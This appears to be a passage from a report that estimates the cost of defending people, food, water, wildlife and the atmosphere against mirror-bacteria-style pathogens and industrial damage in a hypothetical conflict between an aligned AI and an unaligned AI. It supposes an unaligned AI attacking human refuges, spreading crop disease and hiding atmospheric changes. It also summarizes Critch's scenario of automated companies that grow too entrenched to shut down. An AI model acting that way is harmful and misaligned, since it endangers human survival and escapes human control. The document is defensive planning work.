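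Finland and Switzerland have already built shelters for most of their people. Finland's shelters have room for about 4.8 million people and Switzerland's for about nine million, together 0.2% of humanity. Many of these shelters have filtered ventilation and can keep their air pressure higher than the pressure outside. Swiss developers who do not build a required shelter must pay a fee, which the government set at 1,400 francs (about $1,750) per place in 2026.

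That provides about one square meter per person, which is enough for a wartime emergency but not for a year. At 20 square meters per person, the two countries' shelters would hold only about 640,000 people. A purpose-built shelter with that much space would cost $150,000 to $260,000 per person at the price Shulman gives for the highest grade of biological laboratory.

| Type of shelter | Cost per person | Cost for eight billion people | Compared with a year's world output |
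|---|---|---|---|
| Kit for an existing home | $1,000 to $10,000 | $8 trillion to $80 trillion | 7% to 67% |
| Swiss-style shelter place | $1,750 | $14 trillion | 12% |
| Laboratory-grade living space | $150,000 to $260,000 | $1,200 trillion to $2,100 trillion | 10 to 17 times |

The world could not afford laboratory-grade space for everyone without a much richer economy. Home kits are affordable if they last. Over ten years, they would cost between 0.7% and 7% of world output annually, compared with at most 0.07% for giving everyone a respirator.

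The kit requires a sealable house and reliable electricity. About 700 million people have no electricity, and more than a billion live in slums, where many homes have gaps in the walls or roof. These families would need new buildings, so the true average may be closer to the top of the range. If the fans drew 30 watts per person, they would use about 7% of the world's electricity, and any long power cut would let outdoor air in.

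A defender might avoid most of the standing cost by designing the kits in advance and making them only after an attack. If the pathogen grew at a steady exponential rate that matched Patel and colleagues' two concentrations, it would double every 2.5 days, and a typical unprotected person would first inhale it around day 298. Factories would have nearly ten months to supply two billion households, which would require 6.7 million kits a day, about twice the world's rate of smartphone production. But people near where the pathogen started would have much less time, and a different growth curve could shorten everyone's warning.

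Protecting outdoor workers could cost more than protecting the homes. Snyder-Beattie estimates that full suits cost $50 to $100 per worker per day. At that price, equipping 100 million outdoor workers for a year would cost $1.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, or 1.5% to 3% of world output. Equipping all one billion vital workers would cost 15% to 30% of world output. Using robots instead would save most of this money because they cannot be infected, though someone would have to disinfect whatever they delivered.

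### Evidence from people who have lived this way

Hospitals already protect people with very weak immune systems in a similar way. Patients recovering from some bone marrow transplants stay in rooms with raised air pressure, at least 12 air changes per hour and filters that stop 99.97% of particles. Such filters alone would give a protection factor of about 3,300, which is 30,000 times too low for the saturating scenario. Patients usually stay for weeks, and many of their infections come from microbes already in their own bodies. Hospital staff can run filtered spaces every day, but their experience is a poor guide to whether the much stronger version would work.

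David Vetter's life is better evidence of how long a person can stay inside. Vetter was born in Texas in 1971 with almost no working immune system, and doctors moved him into a sterile plastic isolator moments after birth. Before anything went in, staff treated it with a sterilizing gas for hours, then aired it for up to a week. Vetter lived in isolators for 12 years and died in 1984, after a bone marrow transplant from his sister introduced a dormant virus that caused cancer.

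The isolator kept deadly infections out for 12 years, but some harmless bacteria got in and lived on Vetter's body. A mirror bacterium that entered the same way might have been fatal. Looking after one child also took a hospital team and a devoted family. NASA built Vetter a suit in 1977 for about $50,000, but he wore it only seven times. As he grew up, he became angry and depressed about the confinement, even though people outside were free to visit, bring supplies and repair the equipment.

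Groups have lived in sealed spaces for shorter periods. Submarine crews stay submerged for about three months, and eight people spent two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. The Biosphere 2 group went hungry, quarreled and needed extra oxygen from outside.

### How long a society could last

In the second year, outdoor concentrations would stay at one million pathogens per cubic meter, 100 times the first-year average, which would raise the required protection factor to about ten billion. In a suit with a protection factor of one million, a worker could spend one hour a year outdoors. A worker who stayed inside the engineered shelter would inhale an average of 0.07 pathogens a year. About 7% of these workers would be infected each year, and about half within a decade.

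Better respirators could solve the indoor part of this problem. If people in the outer shelter wore powered respirators with a protection factor of 10,000, the yearly infection rate would fall to about 0.3%. The respirators would add little to the cost of an engineered shelter. The suits are harder to improve, so a society that meant to live this way for decades would need machines to do nearly all its outdoor work.

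These numbers may be too pessimistic, because they combine an extreme concentration with the smallest possible infectious dose. If the outdoor concentration were 100 times lower and it took 100 pathogens to infect someone, the first-year requirement would fall from about 100 million to 10,000, which a powered respirator could meet. Patel and colleagues conclude that defending against their worst scenarios "should not be considered impossible", since the basic technologies exist.

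Other RAND researchers are less hopeful. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) states that "the only reliable defense is prevention". Shelters would protect people but leave forests, wild animals and open fields exposed. The WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to develop and deploy treatments for every species affected. People would need to grow food without open fields for as long as the pathogen persisted.

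The two positions are compatible if shelters are a way to survive until a treatment arrives. The weak assumption is that it would arrive after a year. Some existing antibiotics should kill mirror bacteria, but Cooper and Sweere note that antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection. Kleinman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, conclude from laboratory tests that many existing antibiotics would probably fail. They also found that mirror-image protein fragments were poor vaccines. However, eLife's reviewers objected that the normal versions had not provoked a measurable immune response either, so the experiment could not show that the mirror form was the cause.

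A superhuman researcher might find a treatment sooner, and mass production of protective drugs might let people go outside again. If these efforts failed, system A would have to pay for shelters, suits and indoor food indefinitely, while system B would pay for none of them.

### Refuges for a small population

If protecting everyone failed, a few well-supplied refuges might still prevent extinction. The genetic minimum is low. By a traditional rule in conservation biology, a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable. Estimates for space voyages lasting many generations vary more. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, to allow for disasters and freer choice of partners. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 could be enough if a program controlled who had children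 together.

Keeping a refuge running takes more people than avoiding inbreeding does. Someone has to repair the fans, replace the filters, treat the sick and teach children to do these jobs. A few thousand people could not maintain all the industries that make this equipment, so they would depend on large stockpiles or automated factories. An aligned AI could supply much of the missing expertise and labor if its machines survived.

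Refuges would cost far less than protecting everyone. Laboratory-grade space for 40,000 people would cost $6 billion to $10 billion, less than 0.01% of a year's world output, and space for one million would cost $150 billion to $260 billion. Even if food production and spare parts multiplied the cost tenfold, the smaller refuge would cost less than 0.1% of a year's output. Dividing the people among many sites would be wise, because an unaligned AI could destroy a single refuge with ordinary weapons.

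Plans for refuges usually assume that the disaster will end and the survivors will go out and rebuild. People sheltering from mirror bacteria could not safely leave until they had a treatment, a vaccine or some other way to resist infection. Until then, they could house more people only by building more sealed space, which would cost $150,000 or more per additional person unless machines made construction much cheaper.

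## Protecting food and water

People in sealed shelters still need food and water, and respirators do not stop diseases of wheat or cattle from spreading. Filters and disinfection work well for water but are of little use to farms.

### Why farmland is harder to guard than bodies

Crops use about a tenth of the world's land, according to *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025). Grazing land covers roughly twice as much. The cropland alone is about 1,800 square meters per person, 90 times the 20 square meters of shelter assumed earlier. A field is also harder to protect than a person's lungs, because a respirator only has to clean the air at one opening, while wind, rain, insects and birds reach a field from every side.

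Covering all cropland not already under greenhouses would cost about $75 trillion, or more than 60% of a year's world output, even at $5 per square meter, a low price for a plastic greenhouse. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that greenhouses covered 1.3 million hectares in 2019. That is less than 0.1% of cropland. Simple greenhouses also need open vents to stay cool, so they would keep out many insects but few airborne spores.

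The world's main crops are too alike. Wheat supplies about 20% of the calories and protein people eat, according to *A 6-hour light-dark cycle reduces photosynthesis and leaf greenness in spring wheat* (2025). Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, and together provide more than 40% of the world's calories. Farmers also tend to plant the same few high-yielding varieties. In 1970, about 85% of American maize shared a genetic trait that happened to make it vulnerable to a fungus, and the country lost around 15% of its crop.

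But food is easier to defend than bodies because people can replace it. American seed companies switched to resistant maize within about two years, and few people outside farming noticed the loss. A defender can let a harvest die if people have something else to eat, so the cost of defending food depends mainly on the price of substitutes.

### Water

Water is much easier to protect than crops because most drinking water in rich countries passes through treatment plants, where a few workers and machines can clean a whole city's supply.

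Treating river or lake water typically costs 10 to 50 cents per cubic meter, excluding pipes. If everyone used 100 liters a day at home, the world would need about 300 billion cubic meters a year. At 50 cents per cubic meter, treating it would cost $150 billion a year, or 0.12% of world output, and much of that spending already happens. Large desalination plants force seawater through membranes that hold back salt and anything bigger, including every known microbe. The water sells for roughly 50 cents to $1 per cubic meter, so supplying all household water this way would cost at most about $300 billion a year.

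Farmers irrigate with about 2,800 billion cubic meters of water a year. Treating all of it at 50 cents per cubic meter would cost $1.4 trillion a year, so a defender would do better to leave it untreated and monitor the crops.

Waterborne disease is rare in rich countries because cities keep sewage away from drinking water, filter the water, and disinfect it with chlorine or ultraviolet light. They also leave a little chlorine in the pipes and keep the pressure up so that leaks flow outward. In 1900, about 100 in every 100,000 Americans caught typhoid. By 2006 the rate was about 0.1, and most of those patients had caught it abroad.

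These barriers can fail together if they share a weakness. In 1993, a parasite that tolerates chlorine got through a poorly performing filtration plant in Milwaukee and made about 400,000 people ill. The illness cost around $96 million in medical care and lost work. Milwaukee later added ozone, which kills the parasite, to protect the city if the filters fail again. Chlorine also does not remove most poisons, but carbon filters and desalination membranes remove many of them.

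The larger gap is in poor countries. In 2024, about 2.1 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. World Bank economists estimated in 2016 that extending safe water and sanitation to everyone would cost about $114 billion a year in capital spending until 2030, or 0.1% of today's world output. This would be worth doing even without the threat of attack, because unsafe water, poor sanitation and poor hygiene kill more than a million people a year.

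Treatment plants need electricity, chemicals and staff, so an attack on any of these could stop the water supply. The staff shortages that ALLFED warns of in an extreme pandemic could also severely limit it. Households can manage for a while because a person drinks only about three liters a day, which they can boil or disinfect with a few drops of household bleach.

### Watching for crop and livestock disease

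Farm surveillance is cheap compared with what it protects. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, which looks for pests and diseases on farms and responds to them, has an annual budget of a little over $1.1 billion, about 0.2% of what American farmers earn from crops and livestock. The same share worldwide would be roughly $10 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of world output.

A defender could afford to do far more. If inspectors collected one mixed sample a week from every 1,000 hectares of cropland and spent $100 collecting and sequencing each one, the 1.5 million weekly samples would cost about $8 billion a year.

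Surveillance is only useful if somebody acts on it quickly. The United Kingdom responded too slowly to its 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth, a viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs that seldom kills adult animals but spreads very easily. At least 57 farms already had the disease when officials confirmed the first case on February 20, and the government waited three more days before banning livestock movement nationwide. By the end of September, the disease had reached 2,026 farms and the authorities had slaughtered more than six million animals.

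The epidemic cost the government over £3 billion and private businesses over £5 billion, a total of about £4 million for each infected farm. Much of the private loss fell on hotels and other tourist businesses, because officials had closed footpaths and told people to stay away from the countryside. The total was a little under 1% of the country's annual output. The Treasury put the net loss to the economy below 0.2%, because people who canceled a trip to the countryside mostly spent the money on something else.

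When foot-and-mouth returned in 2007, the government banned livestock movements on the day it confirmed the disease. Only eight farms were infected, and the outbreak cost about £150 million. The quick ban probably explains part of the difference from the earlier outbreak. The 2007 virus was also easier to trace because it came from a known laboratory site nearby.

Detection can still be slow. In 2024, American officials announced that bird flu had infected dairy cows, but genetic evidence suggested that the virus had already been spreading among them for about four months. The cows gave less milk and most recovered, so farmers had little reason to suspect bird flu.

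An unaligned AI could cause many outbreaks of crop and livestock disease, whereas a human attacker might cause one. The National Academies' *Human and Agricultural Health Systems* (2002) raised the question of how many outbreaks the United States could manage at once, and judged that the size and complexity of the country's farming left it vulnerable to diseases from abroad. Slaughtering herds and burning fields works when a disease is in a few places, but if it is already everywhere, these measures destroy the food they are meant to save, and the defender needs substitutes.

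### Using the harvest better

The quickest substitute is food now fed to animals. According to García Martínez and colleagues' review, 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animal feed, and another 9% go to biofuel and other uses. Chickens need about eight calories of feed for each calorie of food they provide, and cattle need more than 30. If all crops went to people, the calorie supply would rise by about 70%, enough for roughly four billion more people.

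On that estimate, the world could lose about 41% of its harvest and still have as many calories as it has now. This would cover the loss of all its wheat and help make up for the losses from an attack on the industries that support farming. Without synthetic fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields of the four main staples would fall by 35% to 48%.

Feeding crops to people also limits the damage from livestock disease. If a disease killed every grain-fed chicken and pig, people could eat the grain themselves and would get more calories from it than they had from the meat and eggs. They would need another source of vitamin B12 and some minerals. Losing grass-fed cattle and sheep would be a greater loss, because people cannot digest grass.

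Cutting waste would provide a smaller reserve. About 13% of food never reaches a shop, and people throw away another 19%. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that if food prices tripled, waste after harvest would fall from over 24% to between 6% and 10%. But at those prices many poor families would go hungry, so governments would have to ration food or give people money to buy it.

### Storing more food

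If nearly all farming failed, better use of the harvest would not be enough. The world's food stocks would last about six months, according to García Martínez and colleagues. Those stocks are also spread very unevenly among countries, with China holding about half of the world's stored wheat.

Grain is cheap to buy. A person who needs 2,300 kilocalories a day could get them from about 680 grams of wheat, which costs 17 cents at $250 a ton. A year's supply for 8.2 billion people would weigh two billion tons and cost about $510 billion, or 0.4% of world output. Storage at $25 a ton, roughly what American grain elevators charge, would add $50 billion a year.

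The main difficulty in building this reserve is getting enough grain. The world harvests about three billion tons of cereals a year, and filling the reserve over ten years would take about 7% of every harvest. Buying that much could raise prices for people who already struggle to afford food. A defender would have to start years before an attack. Once the reserve was full, the defender could sell old grain as it bought new, and would pay mainly for storage.

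Storing enough food for a disaster that disrupts farming for five to ten years would be extremely expensive compared with making food in other ways, according to *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022). The grain alone would cost $2.6 trillion to $5.1 trillion at current prices, and buying that much would raise prices. A stockpile is better suited to feeding people while food factories are being built.

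### Food from factories

Microbes can turn natural gas into protein, and enzymes can turn wood and straw into sugar. Both processes can run in closed tanks that a crop disease cannot reach.

In the gas process described in the 2022 study, bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas, together with oxygen, ammonia and some minerals. Each gram of methane yields about 0.8 grams of bacteria. Machines then remove the water, break open the cells and dry them into a powder that is about 70% protein. García Martínez and colleagues put the cost of a large plant at $251 million and its output at 100,800 tons a year.

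An adult needs about 60 grams of protein a day, which 86 grams of the powder would supply. Making enough for everyone would take about 2,500 factories and $640 billion, not counting equipment to supply the oxygen. Building around the clock would cut construction time to about a third but raise labor costs by 47%. At that pace, the industry could meet 7% to 11% of the world's protein needs after one year and 100% in 2.5 to 4.5 years.

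People could not live on the powder alone. Unprocessed bacteria contain so much nucleic acid (DNA and RNA) that eating more than about 234 kilocalories of them a day could cause gout or kidney stones. Heat treatment removes much of it, and fungal protein treated this way has been sold for years. But when the study appeared, nobody had published research on how well people digest these bacteria.

Sugar would have to provide most of the energy. The 2025 review estimates that a day's calories would cost $0.43 to $0.91 as sugar made from plant fiber and $1.65 to $2.81 as protein from microbes grown on methane. If people got 450 kilocalories from the protein and 1,850 from sugar, their food would cost about $0.70 to $1.30 a day. Feeding all 8.2 billion people this way for a year would cost $2 trillion to $3.9 trillion, or about 2% to 3% of world output. The added cost would be smaller because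 people would no longer be buying ordinary food.

This diet would lack fats, vitamins and minerals. Factories already make 140,000 tons of vitamin C a year, enough to give everyone 47 milligrams a day, which is about what an adult needs. The review also describes synthetic fats made from oil, but these could meet only 8% to 17% of the world's calorie needs.

The supply of plant fiber is more worrying. Feeding everyone on sugar made from it would take all the wood people now cut and all the straw and stalks left over from farming. If the crops died, the straw would run out too, and people would have to cut many more trees. Natural gas is more plentiful. Turning all the gas now produced into food would provide nearly three times the calories people need, so the 450 kilocalories in this diet would take only about 7% of current gas production.

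For factory food, timing matters more than price. If production grew steadily from nothing to a full supply in 2.5 to 4.5 years, the range estimated for protein, people would need 1.25 to 2.25 years' worth of stored food in the meantime. Existing stocks would cover only half a year. Storing enough extra grain to fill the gap would cost $380 billion to $890 billion. Without it, billions of people could starve before the factories could feed them.

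A defender could shorten the gap by building some plants in advance. Building a tenth of the 2,500 plants would cost about $64 billion. The companies developing methane-fed protein have mostly aimed to sell it as animal feed, and those sales would pay for part of the equipment in normal times.

### Growing crops indoors

Vertical farms grow plants in stacked layers under electric lamps. They need little land, and a well-sealed one could keep disease out. Their drawback is how much electricity they use.

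Lovat and colleagues give the example of a commercial lettuce farm that uses about five million kilowatt-hours a year to grow 500,000 kilograms, or 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A kilogram of lettuce contains about 120 kilocalories, or roughly 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so the farm turns about 1% of its electricity into food energy. A survey of 19 studies gave a similar average. Lovat and colleagues treat 1% to 2% as the best current practice and think future improvements might raise it to around 10%.

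At 2% efficiency and 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to grow a kilogram of dry food costs about $10, or about $6 for a day's calories. The 2025 review of resilient foods cites a much higher figure from a 2019 study, hundreds of dollars a day. Electricity cannot easily account for the difference, since even at 1% efficiency and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost about $27 a day. The rest must come mainly from buildings, equipment and labor, or from more pessimistic assumptions. The true cost of a large, well-run system is probably between the two estimates.

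| Source of food | Cost per person per day | Feeding everyone for a year, as a share of world output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored grain | $0.17, plus about 2 cents for each year in storage | 0.4% | Immediate, but takes years to stockpile |
| Sugar from plant fiber | $0.43 to $0.91 | 1% to 2% | Fastest if paper mills can convert |
| Methane-fed protein | $1.65 to $2.81 | 4% to 7% | All protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years |
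| Crops under lamps | About $6 for electricity alone | At least 14% | Limited by the supply of electricity |

### How much electricity it would take

Electricity may be a tighter limit than money. At 2,300 kilocalories a day, a person eats about 2.7 kilowatt-hours of food energy, or 976 a year. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about 8,000 terawatt-hours. The electricity needed is:

electricity = food energy ÷ share of electricity that becomes food

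Growing everyone's food under lamps would take 13 to 26 times as much electricity as the world generates, which is about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year. It would take 400,000 terawatt-hours a year if 2% of the electricity became food energy, and 800,000 if 1% did. A diet of staple crops would probably be near the upper end, because only about half of a wheat plant's growth goes into the grain, while nearly all of a lettuce is edible.

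Microbes are much more efficient because they do not need light. Electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and bacteria use the energy in the hydrogen to build protein from carbon dioxide. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide and finds that these bacteria and synthetic fats are the most efficient, turning 10% or more of the energy supplied into food. At 10%, feeding the world would take 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.6 times current electricity generation, and even at 20% it would take more than the world now generates.

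| Method | Efficiency | Electricity needed per year | Compared with world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops under lamps, today | 1% to 2% | 400,000 to 800,000 terawatt-hours | 13 to 26 times |
| Crops under lamps, possible future | 10% | 80,000 terawatt-hours | 2.6 times |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria | 10% | 80,000 terawatt-hours | 2.6 times |

Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, calculated that microbes powered by solar panels yield at least twice as many calories per hectare as any staple crop, so the difficulty would be building the panels rather than finding land. Generating 80,000 terawatt-hours would require about 46 terawatts of solar capacity, which would take 70 years to install at the 2025 rate of roughly 650 gigawatts a year.

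Microbial food made with electricity is also still expensive. In August 2026, the University of Tübingen's *Industrial scale biotech production of proteins and vitamins economically viable* reported a minimum price of $14.24 per kilogram for one kind of yeast. If the yeast provided 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, a day's food would cost about $8. However, García Martínez and colleagues think hydrogen-fed bacteria could compete with foods such as egg powder and whey protein at $4 to $7 per kilogram.

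System A therefore has a strong reason to rely on stored grain, gas and wood while it can, because electricity that goes to food cannot run computers or factories. The share of electricity needed for food would shrink as the economy grew. If the human side had ten times the world's current electricity supply, feeding everyone with hydrogen-fed bacteria would take about a quarter of it.

Indoor crops make more sense for a small refuge. Growing food for 40,000 people would take about two terawatt-hours of electricity a year if 2% of that energy ended up in the food. That is roughly a quarter of a large nuclear reactor's annual output.

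### Wild species, pollinators and soils

Factories could feed people even if most other living things died, but wild species have no equivalent of a respirator or a grain store.

Natural diseases show how hard it is to protect wild species. A fungus introduced to the United States around 1900 killed roughly four billion American chestnut trees, despite efforts to stop it. Another fungus has contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, of which some 90 are probably extinct. European governments did eliminate rabies from foxes in most of western Europe by dropping vaccine baits from aircraft, but that took decades and targeted one known disease in one species. An environmental pathogen such as mirror bacteria might threaten millions of species at once.

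Some of these losses would harm people. Without animal pollinators, world crop production would fall by an estimated 5% to 8%. The staple grains do not need pollinators, so people would lose mainly fruit, vegetables and nuts. Damage to soils would be worse because soil organisms recycle the nutrients plants need. Factories can make fertilizer for fields, but nobody could fertilize every forest, and lost soil can take centuries to form again.

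Putting a price on all the benefits people get from nature is close to meaningless. In 2014, Robert Costanza and colleagues valued them at $125 trillion a year, more than the world's economic output. The economist Michael Toman had called an earlier estimate of this kind "a serious underestimate of infinity", because people could not live without some of the benefits it counted.

Whether an aligned AI must defend wild nature depends first on what the people it serves want. Many people care about whales and rainforests they will never see, and the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conservation in 2019, about 0.15% of its output. That is evidence that people value nature beyond its usefulness, but the money went to protecting it from ordinary threats, and people might choose differently if their own lives were at risk. Some philosophers doubt that wild nature is good overall, because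 so many wild animals starve or die soon after birth.

A stronger reason to protect the biosphere is that extinction is permanent. Christiano's argument assumes that people are still working out what they want in the long run. If an aligned AI let most species disappear to win the conflict, it would have decided part of that for them. This is a reason to keep the option of restoring nature, even if nobody can defend it where it is.

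Preserving that option might be fairly cheap. The Millennium Seed Bank in England already holds seeds from about 40,000 wild plant species. If collecting and freezing seeds, cells and genetic records cost $10,000 per species, covering the roughly two million described species would cost $20 billion. Covering all of the estimated 8.7 million species would cost $87 billion, but scientists would first have to find the undescribed ones. Scientists cannot yet recreate most animals from frozen cells, and stored genes do not preserve the way species live together, so it would also be valuable to keep small living populations in protected buildings.

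Defending ecosystems in place is much harder to justify during the conflict. It could consume any amount of money and still fail, and if the human side lost as a result, the unaligned AI might destroy the same ecosystems anyway. Caring about nature would give the opponent one more thing to threaten. An aligned AI could reasonably put people first, keep backups of as many species as possible, and avoid damaging ecosystems with its own factories.

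## Watching for changes to the atmosphere and climate

Factories can damage the air and climate even if nobody wants to hurt people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes how this might end in extinction. In his scenario, companies hand over their management and then their engineering to software, because companies that keep people in these jobs fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from people. For years they sell people cheap goods, so nobody can make a legal case against them. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The world then gradually runs out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

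The cause in the story is competition. No company is trying to kill anyone, and shutting one down would only make room for another. Systems A and B would face the same pressure.

An attacker who deliberately alters the atmosphere or climate could try to hide it. The defender therefore most needs to know how soon anyone would notice, whereas defending against industrial damage requires knowing how much industry the planet can tolerate.

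### How much industry the planet can take

Oxygen is the least urgent of these worries. The air holds about 1.2 quadrillion tons of it. Burning coal, oil and gas uses about 40 billion tons a year, so:

years until the oxygen is gone = 1.2 quadrillion tons ÷ 40 billion tons a year = 30,000

At a thousand times today's rate, using up all the oxygen in the atmosphere would take 30 years. People would suffer sooner, though they can adapt to much less oxygen than there is at sea level. Losing a third of the atmosphere's oxygen would take ten years at that rate and would leave people on the coast with about as much as residents of La Paz, Bolivia, breathe now.

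Burning fossil fuels could not use up the atmosphere's oxygen, because the fuel would run out first. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives ranges for the amount of carbon in the world's coal, oil and undersea methane. Even at the top of those ranges, burning all of it would use only about 13% of the oxygen, and would take about four years at a thousand times today's rate. Most rocks could not take up much oxygen either, because they are already fully oxidized.

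Carbon dioxide would become dangerous long before the loss of oxygen did. One year of burning at a thousand times today's rate would lower oxygen by about 3%. If oceans and plants absorbed none of the carbon dioxide, its concentration would rise from about 430 parts per million to over 5,000. That would exceed the US limit of 5,000 for an eight-hour working day and cause catastrophic warming.

Machines that burned no fuel would still produce heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square meters, that is:

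20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square meters = 0.04 watts per square meter

A hundredfold increase would bring waste heat to 4 watts per square meter. *Counter-Geoengineering* (de Bolle and Kolemen, 2024) gives the same figure for the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

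Solar power adds much less heat, because the panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs land. If a solar farm yields an average of 20 watts per square meter, supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today would take a million square kilometers. Supplying fifteen times as much would take an area as large as all the world's cropland.

| Energy use | Oxygen lasts, if all energy comes from fuel | Waste heat, if none comes from sun or wind | Share of land covered, if all comes from solar farms |
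|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 30,000 years | 0.04 watts per square meter | 0.7% |
| 100 times today's | 300 years | 4 watts per square meter | 67% |
| 1,000 times today's | 30 years | 40 watts per square meter | More land than exists |

The oxygen column does not account for the limited supply of fuel. Machines could avoid some of these limits by putting solar panels in deserts, at sea or in space.

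At 2% growth a year, energy use would take more than 200 years to rise a hundredfold. An automated economy that doubled every year would get there in less than seven. If people could tolerate one extra watt of heat per square meter, A and B would have to share an energy allowance of about 25 times today's use, with solar and wind power exempt. If B ignored the limit and used up the whole allowance, A would have to stop growing, move its industry off the planet or pay to cool the Earth. A could lose far more influence by growing more slowly than by paying for any of the monitoring equipment described below.

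### How scientists caught a banned gas

The case of CFC-11 shows how well the world can detect a small, hidden change to the air. CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that was used mainly in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production of CFCs by 2010. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leaks should shrink each year.

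Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. It fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production.

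Two other observations suggested a new source. Winds take time to mix air across the equator, so a gas released in the north is more concentrated there, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases largely from eastern Asia. But changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have produced part of the signal, and Montzka and colleagues estimated that the true increase might be as little as half their main figure.

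Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found the main source of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team explain that two stations, on islands in South Korea and Japan, had recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air blew past. The team used weather models to trace the air back to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase, and nobody has traced all of the rest to a source.

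The extra emissions began around 2013. Scientists published the discovery about five years later and identified the region after about six. By then, tens of thousands of tons of extra CFC-11 had entered the air. Montzka and colleagues use an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for the gas, so half of any release is still in the air after about 40 years.

The instruments could measure a change of one part per trillion, but the researchers needed several years of data to separate a new source from natural variation, and there were too few stations. The team writes that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the factories had been a few hundred kilometers farther south or west.

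Chinese authorities promised a crackdown soon after the source became public, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that the region's emissions returned to their earlier level in 2019. An unaligned AI would have no reason to cooperate in this way, so a defender would also need a way to stop the industry responsible.

### What better monitoring would cost

Gas-monitoring stations are cheap. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the ozone treaties, itemizes their costs in *Updates to the cost estimates associated with enhancing regional atmospheric monitoring* (2025). The most capable kind of station has an instrument that separates and identifies the gases in the air about 4,400 times a year. A simpler station collects air in flasks every other day for analysis in a laboratory.

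| Item | Frequent measurements on site | Flasks filled by hand every other day |
|---|---|---|
| Road or path | $5,000 to $170,000 | $5,000 to $170,000 |
| Power connection | $10,000 to $30,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Tower | $150,000 to $1 million | $50,000 to $370,000 |
| Building | $30,000 to $100,000 | $7,000 to $10,000 |
| Instruments or sampling equipment | $400,000 to $500,000 | $28,000 to $73,000 |
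| Total to build | $0.6 million to $1.8 million | $95,000 to $630,000 |

These items cost about $50,000 to $130,000 a year for the more capable station. Staff, calibration and data processing cost extra, so $500,000 a year is a reasonable guess for the total.

The network still has large gaps. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 report that found coverage largely absent in all of South America, most of Africa and much of Asia. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) identifies ten locations where new stations would fill the major gaps. Building all ten would cost $18 million, or $1.8 million each. In June 2026, the treaty's fund agreed to support pilot projects, and Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam have expressed interest in hosting stations.

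A defender would want more than ten stations. In its maps, the Secretariat assumes that a station can sample emissions within roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometers. About 190 circles with a radius of 500 kilometers would have the same total area as the world's land. A network of 200 stations would cost up to $360 million to build and about $100 million a year to run. If the equipment lasted ten years, the total cost would average about $136 million a year, or 0.0001% of world output.

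Such a network has to be started years before it is needed. The Secretariat recommends six months of occasional sampling at a new site, then two years of regular sampling, before the expensive instrument is installed. This makes sense for a treaty organization that has to justify each expense, but a defender could save time by installing everything at once and accepting that some sites would prove unsuitable.

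Satellites cover places that stations miss. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths of light, so an instrument in orbit can use sunlight reflected from the ground to measure the carbon dioxide or methane in the air. Some satellites can pick out the plume from a single power plant or leaking pipeline. Rare gases such as CFC-11 are much harder to trace from orbit. Other instruments measure the Earth's temperature, the particles in its upper atmosphere and the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat.

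NASA spent about $2.2 billion on Earth science in 2024, including its satellites. Ten times that would be $22 billion, or 0.02% of world output. The ocean absorbs most of the extra heat from global warming, and about 4,000 drifting floats track its temperature for roughly $40 million a year. Researchers also measure the slow decline of oxygen in the atmosphere, which loses about 20 of every million oxygen molecules each year. Burning fuel removes more than that, but plants put some back.

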